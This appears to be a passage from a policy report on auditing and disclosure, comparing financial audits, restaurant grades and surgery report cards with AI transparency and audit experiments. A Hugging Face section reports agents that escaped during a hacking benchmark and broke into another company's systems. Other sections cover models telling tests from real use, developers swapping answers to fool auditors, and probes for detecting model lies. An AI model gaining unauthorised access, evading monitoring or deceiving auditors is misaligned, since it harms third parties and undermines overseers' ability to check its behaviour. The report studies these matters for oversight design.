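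The board has also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. But it still acts against auditors, and in November 2026 it moved to strip 97 firms of their registration. O'Bannon (2026), in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, calls this the largest such revocation in the board's history.

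The courts may limit the board's powers further. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC can't impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own tribunals, because defendants have a right to a jury. The board also disciplines auditors through in-house proceedings, and it has no authority to bring such cases in federal court instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Audit Watchdog's Future at Risk After Supreme Court's SEC Ruling* (2024). One accountant has challenged the board's funding, appointments and tribunals as unconstitutional. In June 2026 an appeals court decided only that the accountant couldn't sue anonymously, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

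A new AI oversight body would have the same weaknesses if Congress copied the board's design. Congress might be wise to give it clear authority to sue from the start.

### Whether inspections improved audits

Some countries, including China, long refused to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect their auditors. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the US, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it couldn't to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. This is fairly good evidence that auditors work harder when someone might check their work, though countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways.

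Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the board began inspecting their auditors. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, although the study can't show that the figures had become more reliable.

Inspections may also have pushed out weak auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that these firms had done worse work than those that stayed. The published inspection reports seem to have mattered less. In 2010 Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found no sign that clients used the reports to choose between auditors. One likely reason is that the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

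These studies suggest that inspections made ordinary audits somewhat better. They don't show whether inspections prevented another failure like Enron's, because such failures are too rare to support a conclusion.

### What the reforms cost

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, found that large companies pay more for compliance in dollars, but the burden is heavier for small ones. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* summarises an earlier GAO report, which found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion. At those rates, a company with revenue of $50 million would pay $570,000, and one with revenue of $5 billion would pay $6.5 million.

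Most of the complaints are about the audit of internal controls required by Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Representative Ann Wagner said at a House hearing in 2025 that this audit can cost a small company more than $1 million a year (Ho, 2025, *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*). Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below the $75 million threshold at which Section 404 first applied. He found that the section led companies to report their earnings more cautiously, but that complying with it reduced the market value of small companies overall.

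Congress has permanently exempted companies under $75 million from this audit. In 2011 the SEC's staff considered relief for companies worth between $75 million and $250 million, but found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of protection for investors (Claims Journal, 2011). Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay later estimated that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that exempt companies lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unfixed. The earnings figure is much less certain because the researchers had to infer which companies had undisclosed problems.

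Neither side has clearly won this argument, but it supports exempting small AI companies from the most expensive audits, as the state laws on frontier developers already do. A $1 million audit could ruin a start-up that sells hiring software, while any developer large enough to need an audit in Illinois could afford it.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, was once worth about €24 billion. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion, roughly a quarter of its balance sheet, probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for about a decade.

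Wirecard's missing money was supposedly in bank accounts that a trustee held in Asia. According to the Financial Times, for three years EY did not ask a bank in Singapore to confirm up to €1 billion that Wirecard said it had there, and relied instead on documents from the company and the trustee. Confirming cash with the bank is one of the most basic steps in an audit. Germany had modern accounting rules, a securities regulator and limits on how long an auditor could serve, but none of these helped much when the auditor accepted those documents without checking with the bank.

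Outsiders had raised the alarm years earlier. After the Financial Times published a whistleblower's allegations in 2019, the German regulator banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Years of clean audits by EY had made Wirecard look like the victim. In 2023 the German audit watchdog fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

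### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies predict whether a borrower will repay, whereas auditors check accounts of what has already happened. This makes rating agencies a better comparison for the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, who would judge whether a model's future benefits outweigh its risks.

Moody's, the oldest of the large credit rating agencies, had rated bonds for about a century when American house prices began to fall. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models relied heavily on data from years when house prices were rising. The banks that assembled the securities paid for the ratings, and because a few large banks supplied much of the business, they could threaten to take it to a rival. Financial regulations required many investors to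 hold highly rated securities, which created demand for top ratings whether or not they were accurate.

In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have an independent board assign rating agencies to securities of this kind, which would have stopped banks from choosing their own. The final law required the SEC to study the idea instead. The SEC never put such a system in place, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

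AI verifiers would work under similar conditions, with a few very large clients, models built on a short and fairly calm history, and customers who legally need their approval. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke a verifier's licence is a real improvement on the rules for rating agencies in 2006.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Financial auditors have had agreed standards for decades, which AI auditors mostly lack. Financial auditors also have better evidence, because every transaction has another party. They can ask the bank about the cash and the customer about the debt. Most evidence about an AI model exists only inside the company that made it, though a cloud provider could confirm how much computing power a developer rented. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight will begin too late unless there are records from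 the time of the events and truly independent verification. Requiring developers to log each safety test as it runs would at least make it harder for them to invent one later.

Company accounts also cover a fixed period. An auditor who signs off in March on the year to December is judging a year that is over, so later events don't change whether the opinion was correct. An AI developer can change a model every week, so an audit may no longer describe the model in use. The oversight board is slower still. The inspection results it published in August 2026 mostly concerned audits of 2024 accounts, and AI companies have replaced their leading models several times since then.

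Financial auditing and AI auditing both depend on a few firms, which weakens enforcement. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial, partly because a conviction might have left only three large audit firms. If only two or three organisations can audit a frontier AI developer, a regulator will hesitate to disqualify one of them, even if its work is poor.

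The most important difference between financial and AI auditing is who uses the result. Investors read company accounts because their money is at stake. If they learn that the accounts are wrong, they can sell their shares, vote out directors or sue the company and its auditor. Third parties harmed by an AI system have far fewer options. The closest equivalents to investors are probably insurers and large business customers, who could refuse to cover or buy a system without a credible audit. AI developers have investors too, but an investor can profit from a model whose developer skipped the test for weapons risks, as long as nothing goes wrong before the investor sells.

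## Studies of public disclosure, from restaurant grades to AI developers' reports

Disclosure laws rely on readers, rather than auditors, to pressure companies. Economists have studied these laws for decades in restaurants, hospitals and chemical plants, and the most famous success is much less certain than it first seemed.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

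Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue had no connection with hygiene scores before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business, so Jin and Leslie also looked at illness. They estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

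The 20% figure was influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly 30 jurisdictions that have adopted restaurant grades since the study came out. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates they found over adopting grades.

Ho and colleagues initially believed the figure too. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area, they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. To find out why the fall had been so visible in Los Angeles, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous. Los Angeles County had about 1,700 confirmed salmonella cases a year in the late 1990s but only about 200 salmonella admissions.

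In the longer record they found a salmonella epidemic that had spread across Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently from one large egg ranch. The epidemic was dying out just as Los Angeles introduced its grade cards. Neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, had much the same decline.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
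| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles grades begin) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, where the epidemic did not occur. When Ho and colleagues applied the same model to the other Southern California counties, they found about the same apparent benefit from new grades as in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

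They also found a problem in Jin and Leslie's model, which used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison because restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect them. The model assumed that outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-related illness and for these other disorders followed the same trend. In the rest of Southern California, food-related admissions fell by about 17% while the others rose by about 9%, but the model replaced both with a fall of about 5%. Admissions in Los Angeles had changed by almost the same amounts as in the neighbouring counties, but compared with that 5% fall, its food-related admissions seemed to fall unusually fast and its other admissions to rise unusually fast. When Ho and colleagues separated the two trends, the estimated reduction in food-related admissions due to grades went from roughly a quarter to nothing. When they made the same correction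 but kept the rest of California as the comparison, the estimate shrank without disappearing, so the result depends heavily on which counties are used for comparison.

In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accept that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant. The epidemic is the better explanation, since the decline began years before the cards, and egg producers introduced testing and vaccination in the meantime. But the hospital data are too noisy to rule out that grades modestly reduced illness.

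Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the other two results, on inspection scores and revenue. Later work supports the idea that customers respond to disclosure. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a San Francisco experiment in which posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to get a second one.

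But the grades can lose their value. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho studied over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, he found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Customers learn very little from an A if nearly every restaurant has one.

### Report cards for heart surgery

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing similar figures in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons usually know more about a patient than any database contains, so they can still improve their published scores by declining the riskiest cases. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said these report cards had led them to accept only healthier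 candidates.

Most earlier studies looked only at patients who had the operation, and found that fewer of them died after the report cards began. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, pointed out that this would also happen if surgeons turned away the sickest patients. Their study instead followed elderly heart attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack.

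Heart attack patients in the two states became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass, from a base of 13%. All the extra operations went to healthier patients, who benefited a little. Among patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Hospital spending increased by about 4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker and depended on which year the researchers assumed the report cards took effect.

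Sicker heart attack patients did become more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good overall, at least in the short run. The sickest patients got worse care even though the published measure, which was meant to help them, improved. When the researchers analyzed only bypass patients, they found lower death rates, as the earlier studies had.

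### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987 large American factories have had to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* notes that reported releases of more than 300 chemicals fell by over 45%. It adds that this doesn't prove disclosure worked, because there are no figures for plants outside the programme to show what would have happened without it.

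Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, partly avoided this problem by studying oil refineries in states with different rules. Refineries became much cleaner after 1987, but Bui attributes this mainly to ordinary limits on other pollutants, because equipment that removes one pollutant often removes toxic chemicals too. Refineries also had lower toxic emissions in states that set their own reduction goals. Bui corrected a flaw in the method of earlier research, which had suggested that investors punished dirty companies when the figures came out, and found no significant effect for oil companies. The inventory most probably helped by giving state and local governments information they could use to regulate.

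It was less useful to ordinary residents. The Transparency Policy Project points out that a weight in pounds doesn't show how poisonous a chemical is or how much of it reaches people, and that the 2004 figures came out only in April 2006. Factories also estimated their own releases, and falls in their reported air emissions didn't always match the readings from government monitors.

### When disclosure works, and the case against it

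Disclosure seems to work best when the measure is simple and its readers can act on it. A diner can see a poor grade in a restaurant's window and eat elsewhere. A family living beside a refinery can't move as easily, but a state official can use the refinery's figures to set a limit. Even a simple measure becomes unreliable when the people being measured, or those friendly to them, control what goes into it. Surgeons, for example, could choose their patients, and factories could choose how to estimate their emissions.

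The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such successes are too rare to justify mandating disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that people face far too many disclosures, most of them too long, about decisions they would rather not study. Simplifying the documents rarely helps because the choices, such as a mortgage or a cancer treatment, are complicated. Lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and few people object to it, so it can take the place of a rule that would do more good. Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the Los Angeles grades as a model of simplification but, as Ho and colleagues note, later expressed doubts about the "sensational" fall in illness.

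Ryan Bubb, another law professor, replied in 2015 that some disclosures work and that the evidence doesn't justify rejecting them all. George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman agree with the critics that most people ignore disclosures. But they argue that a duty to disclose can change how a company behaves even if its customers never read the disclosures, because managers don't want to publish something embarrassing.

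Ben-Shahar and Schneider are persuasive about documents aimed at consumers, and very few chatbot users are likely to ever read a developer's safety framework. But even a few researchers, journalists and officials who do read it could put real pressure on the developer, provided the document is precise enough for them to catch a broken promise.

### What AI developers disclose

The best-known measure of openness among AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, it scores each company on 100 aspects of transparency, covering how the company builds its main model, how the model works and how people use it. A company earns one point for each item it discloses, whether or not the information is flattering.

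| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | 95 |

All eight companies in both of the first two editions of Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index improved their scores, by 19 points on average, although OpenAI gained only one. This suggests that a public ranking can encourage companies to disclose more. The later fall in scores is harder to interpret, because the index's team says it added new items in 2025 and made several old ones more demanding. Some of the companies were also new to the index.

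*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM the highest score, 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. It found that companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* adds that the 13 companies in the index share little or nothing about environmental and social impact. The missing information about effects matters most for policy, because outsiders can't tell whether AI is causing harm if only the developer has the data.

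Economic theory predicts that companies will disclose information to avoid looking as if they have something to hide. The index makes it easy to see which companies don't, but the gap between scores of 95 and 14 suggests that many lose little by staying silent. IBM may have more reason to disclose because it sells mostly to other businesses, which may care more than consumers do about where a model's training data came from.

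AI developers can sometimes save money by withholding information about their training data, even when the law requires them to disclose it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. A violation can cost up to $2,500 under the state's unfair competition law, whereas an honest disclosure might help somebody win a copyright or privacy case. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, far more than even thousands of maximum penalties would cost.

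The index measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its products are. Its annual scores also go out of date quickly. The 2025 scores for OpenAI and Anthropic were based on o3 and Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced.

### Safety frameworks under SB 53

When a large frontier developer makes a material change to its safety framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published revised frameworks in 2026, the law's first year. Readers can therefore see each company's current commitments, but it is much harder to find out which earlier ones were dropped.

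*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these documents from seven developers, including versions from before the law. Zhu traced 710 commitments and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a promise's scope, how binding it was, or what would happen if a model crossed a danger threshold. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation of the revision would learn about the change.

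The explanations that companies published for eight of the revisions didn't make most of the changes clear. Of the 392 material changes in those revisions, the explanations left out 30% and described another 34% too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed or in which direction. For example, Google DeepMind had once set a threshold for AI that accelerates research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Outsiders could have tried to check whether research had doubled in speed, but they have no definite standard for "substantially".

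Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't claim that they meant to hide anything, since people who write announcements may naturally talk about what is new.

The new law hasn't obviously helped. The rate of unidentified changes was 60% in revisions before 2026 and 67% in later ones, but eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law made a difference. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because AI models helped with the coding and carried out all the reliability checks, and they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was vague or clear. The main pattern held when different models repeated part of the work.

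Anthropic discloses its revisions better than the others in the group, but not completely. It published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of seven revisions, but not for the largest, which had 86 material changes. It also keeps a separate framework for legal compliance, with a list of the changes in each version, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the list. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. This would take developers little work and would help future auditors in Illinois, who will otherwise judge a developer against whatever promises remain.

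Some developers may not be complying with SB 53. Zhu found 44 material changes to xAI's framework between December 2025 and June 2026, and no explanation for them. This isn't necessarily a breach, because the law doesn't define a material change and a company may keep a separate document for legal purposes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this and said that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written. The law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because vagueness protects them from such accusations.

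Some of the most useful information under SB 53 never reaches the public. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues say there is little guidance on what developers should disclose about such models (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). They suggest that developers report what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

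### The Hugging Face breach

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack by OpenAI's escaped agents began on 8 July 2026 and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

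SB 53 did not require a report. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test.

The Act exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is sensible because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and reporting every instance would overwhelm officials. But the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that cybersecurity experts had built to measure hacking skills, not to test whether agents would attack another company. A regulator might therefore dispute the exemption, but it would still have to show that the deception involved a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A clearer rule would require a report whenever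 a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, even if it does no serious damage.

A broader rule wouldn't have revealed the breach any sooner. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers an incident, which would have given OpenAI until 4 August, but OpenAI went public within a day. The delay came earlier, when OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its researchers. Reporting duties depend on such monitoring, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

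A legal duty would have made more difference to what OpenAI disclosed. Forlini notes that OpenAI's 37-page report, published on 26 August, omitted the instructions researchers had given the agents and contained no code. Hugging Face's report, published four weeks earlier, was slightly shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. The public learned a good deal because the victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company that could investigate and chose to publish. If the agents had broken into a small hospital, or had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there might have been no second account to compare with OpenAI's.

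The breach also exposed a gap in SB 53's requirement that developers publish a report before deploying a new model. The model that led the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI hadn't released, so OpenAI didn't have to publish one. The law's assessments of internal use are most relevant to this kind of danger, but they are confidential, so outsiders can't see whether they included a warning about it.

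### A secret framework for testing models

The US government also keeps its own rules for reviewing AI models confidential. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to the most advanced models. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor reported that the White House planned to brief companies on it but wouldn't say whether the framework would be published.

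In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories included groups that rarely agree about regulation, such as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but argued that the standards and procedures should be public. They warned that if these stayed secret, the largest AI companies could gain an advantage over smaller ones that hadn't seen the rules, and Congress would have to write legislation without knowing how the current system works. In November "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", in The Information, reported that the administration was still refusing.

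The government has good reason to keep individual test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them. That doesn't justify hiding which risks it tests for, what counts as a failure, or what happens to a model that fails. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model that completed a federal review passed a demanding test or an easy one.

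## Experiments on what an AI auditor can detect

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can miss problems. What it can establish depends on how many tests it runs, how much of the system it can see, which measure it uses and how soon the system changes.

### What a clean run of tests proves

The rule of thumb that *n* clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of about 3/*n* takes only a few lines to derive. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, it passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

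(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could fail in 100,000 of them without contradicting the audit. The real number might be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million clean tests.

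In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a flawed AI model would pass every safety test. Drug regulators require the same calculation when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result in 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
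|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Suites of this size can detect common failures but will probably miss rare ones. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts would almost never get through AdvBench without a failure, so a clean result is good evidence that the model fails less often than that. But a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would usually pass, so a clean result is almost no evidence against failures that rare.

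The calculation assumes the tests are independent, and they usually aren't. Test writers often take one request and reword it many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose 3,000 prompts consist of 120 requests with 25 versions each, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The 3,000 prompts then contain about as much information as 880 independent ones, by the standard correction, so the possible failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

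Audit results also depend on how many times the auditor asks each question, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that a single answer misrepresented the model's usual behaviour, as judged by the majority of 20 answers, for about 7.5% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures about 5.5% of the time even at the setting meant to make answers least random.

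Auditors also have to recognise failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, advises readers of a trial that recorded no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Likewise, an AI auditor who uses another model to grade thousands of answers should have to report how often the grader misses a harmful one.

The most doubtful assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular test suites with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary users, though, and the test prompts might be closer to what attackers type. Models can also sometimes distinguish tests from real use, which weakens the evidence from their behavior in tests.

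Auditors can get stronger evidence by using expert attackers as well as by running more prompts. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates, imagining a team of experts who would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. The team would be nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. An ordinary test suite would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. However, the team's whole attack counts as one test even if it involves hundreds of messages, because each message builds on the last.

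An auditor can estimate the 90% figure by letting the team attack a model that is known to be dangerous and counting how often the team succeeds. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report this success rate. Without it, readers of an audit can't tell whether the team failed because the model was safe or because the team wasn't very good.

### Access, data and computing power

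Most arguments about audits concern how much of a model the auditor can see. Goyal and colleagues tested how much this matters compared with the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power it has to analyse the answers.

The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, as a stand-in for the auditor and trained it on examples where they knew the right answer. They varied the probe's access to the model. At the lowest level, the probe had only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind that answer, and later levels added the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation inside a neural network) one at a time, from the layer nearest the output back towards the input. The researchers also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, and ran every combination 64 times.

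| | Measuring a fairness gap | Catching swapped answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 conversations for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
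| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

**Fairness.** The probe estimated a model's demographic parity gap between two groups. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and full access to the hidden layers by only 1 to 3. These differences are large enough to decide an audit, since an auditor who is typically wrong by 10 points can say little about the 9-point gap in the hiring example. The result makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees, so the auditor mainly needs more of them.

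**Swapped answers.** In this test, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's question about one case with the model's answer to a different case. The researchers chose a substitute case that was similar to the real one and had a similar confidence score but the opposite answer. They measured success by the chance that the probe scores a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe would get 1.

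When the probe saw only the final answers, it scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had, because a bare "yes" looks the same whichever case it belongs to. On average, the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first added another 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped. A cruder cheat simply used the most similar case with the opposite answer. The model tended to be unsure about that case, and the probe could detect the swap almost every time from the numerical score alone.

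**Lies.** The language models answered simple true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. Llama, for example, said that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional cuisine. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instructions. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, it averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. It reached 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, and further layers added very little.

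These scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the same probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more examples often lowered the scores, probably because the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie. A developer could therefore honestly report 99% accuracy by this measure for a detector that misses more important kinds of lies.

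#### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can do equally well with less of one and more of the other. For example, in their results for Mistral, an auditor using the largest probe scored 0.86 with 1,000 conversations and no hidden layers, and 0.85 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. If Mistral's developer refused to reveal the hidden layer, it could compensate by giving the auditor about ten times as many conversations.

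For Qwen, more data could not replace access to the model's internals. One hidden layer and 100 conversations gave 0.98, while 3,000 conversations without it gave only 0.88. When the developer swapped the final answers, no amount of data could make up for seeing only those answers. A regulator therefore can't apply the same rule to every audit about how much extra data makes up for less access. It might reasonably let a hiring-software company keep its model's internals secret in return for plenty of data, but not if it suspected the company of faking its answers.

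The experiments differ greatly from a real audit. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, and the researchers needed full access and known answers to train the probes. Better methods might also achieve more with the same resources. The broad pattern for fairness probably holds for larger models because it follows from how the measure is defined, but the exact numbers would probably change.

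### Searching for a hidden objective

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had argued for deeper access two years earlier, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures with unusual triggers. These auditors also can't test the model separately from the filters around it, so they may attribute a filter's refusal to the model.

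An auditor with the weights can train the model further to bring out dangerous abilities. They can also calculate which changes to a prompt push the model most strongly towards a harmful answer, instead of trying changes one by one. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) called black-box access the necessary minimum. They argued that it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and gives results that are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The experiment with swapped answers, which Cen co-authored, suggests that this guarantee holds only if the developer is honest about which answers it returns.

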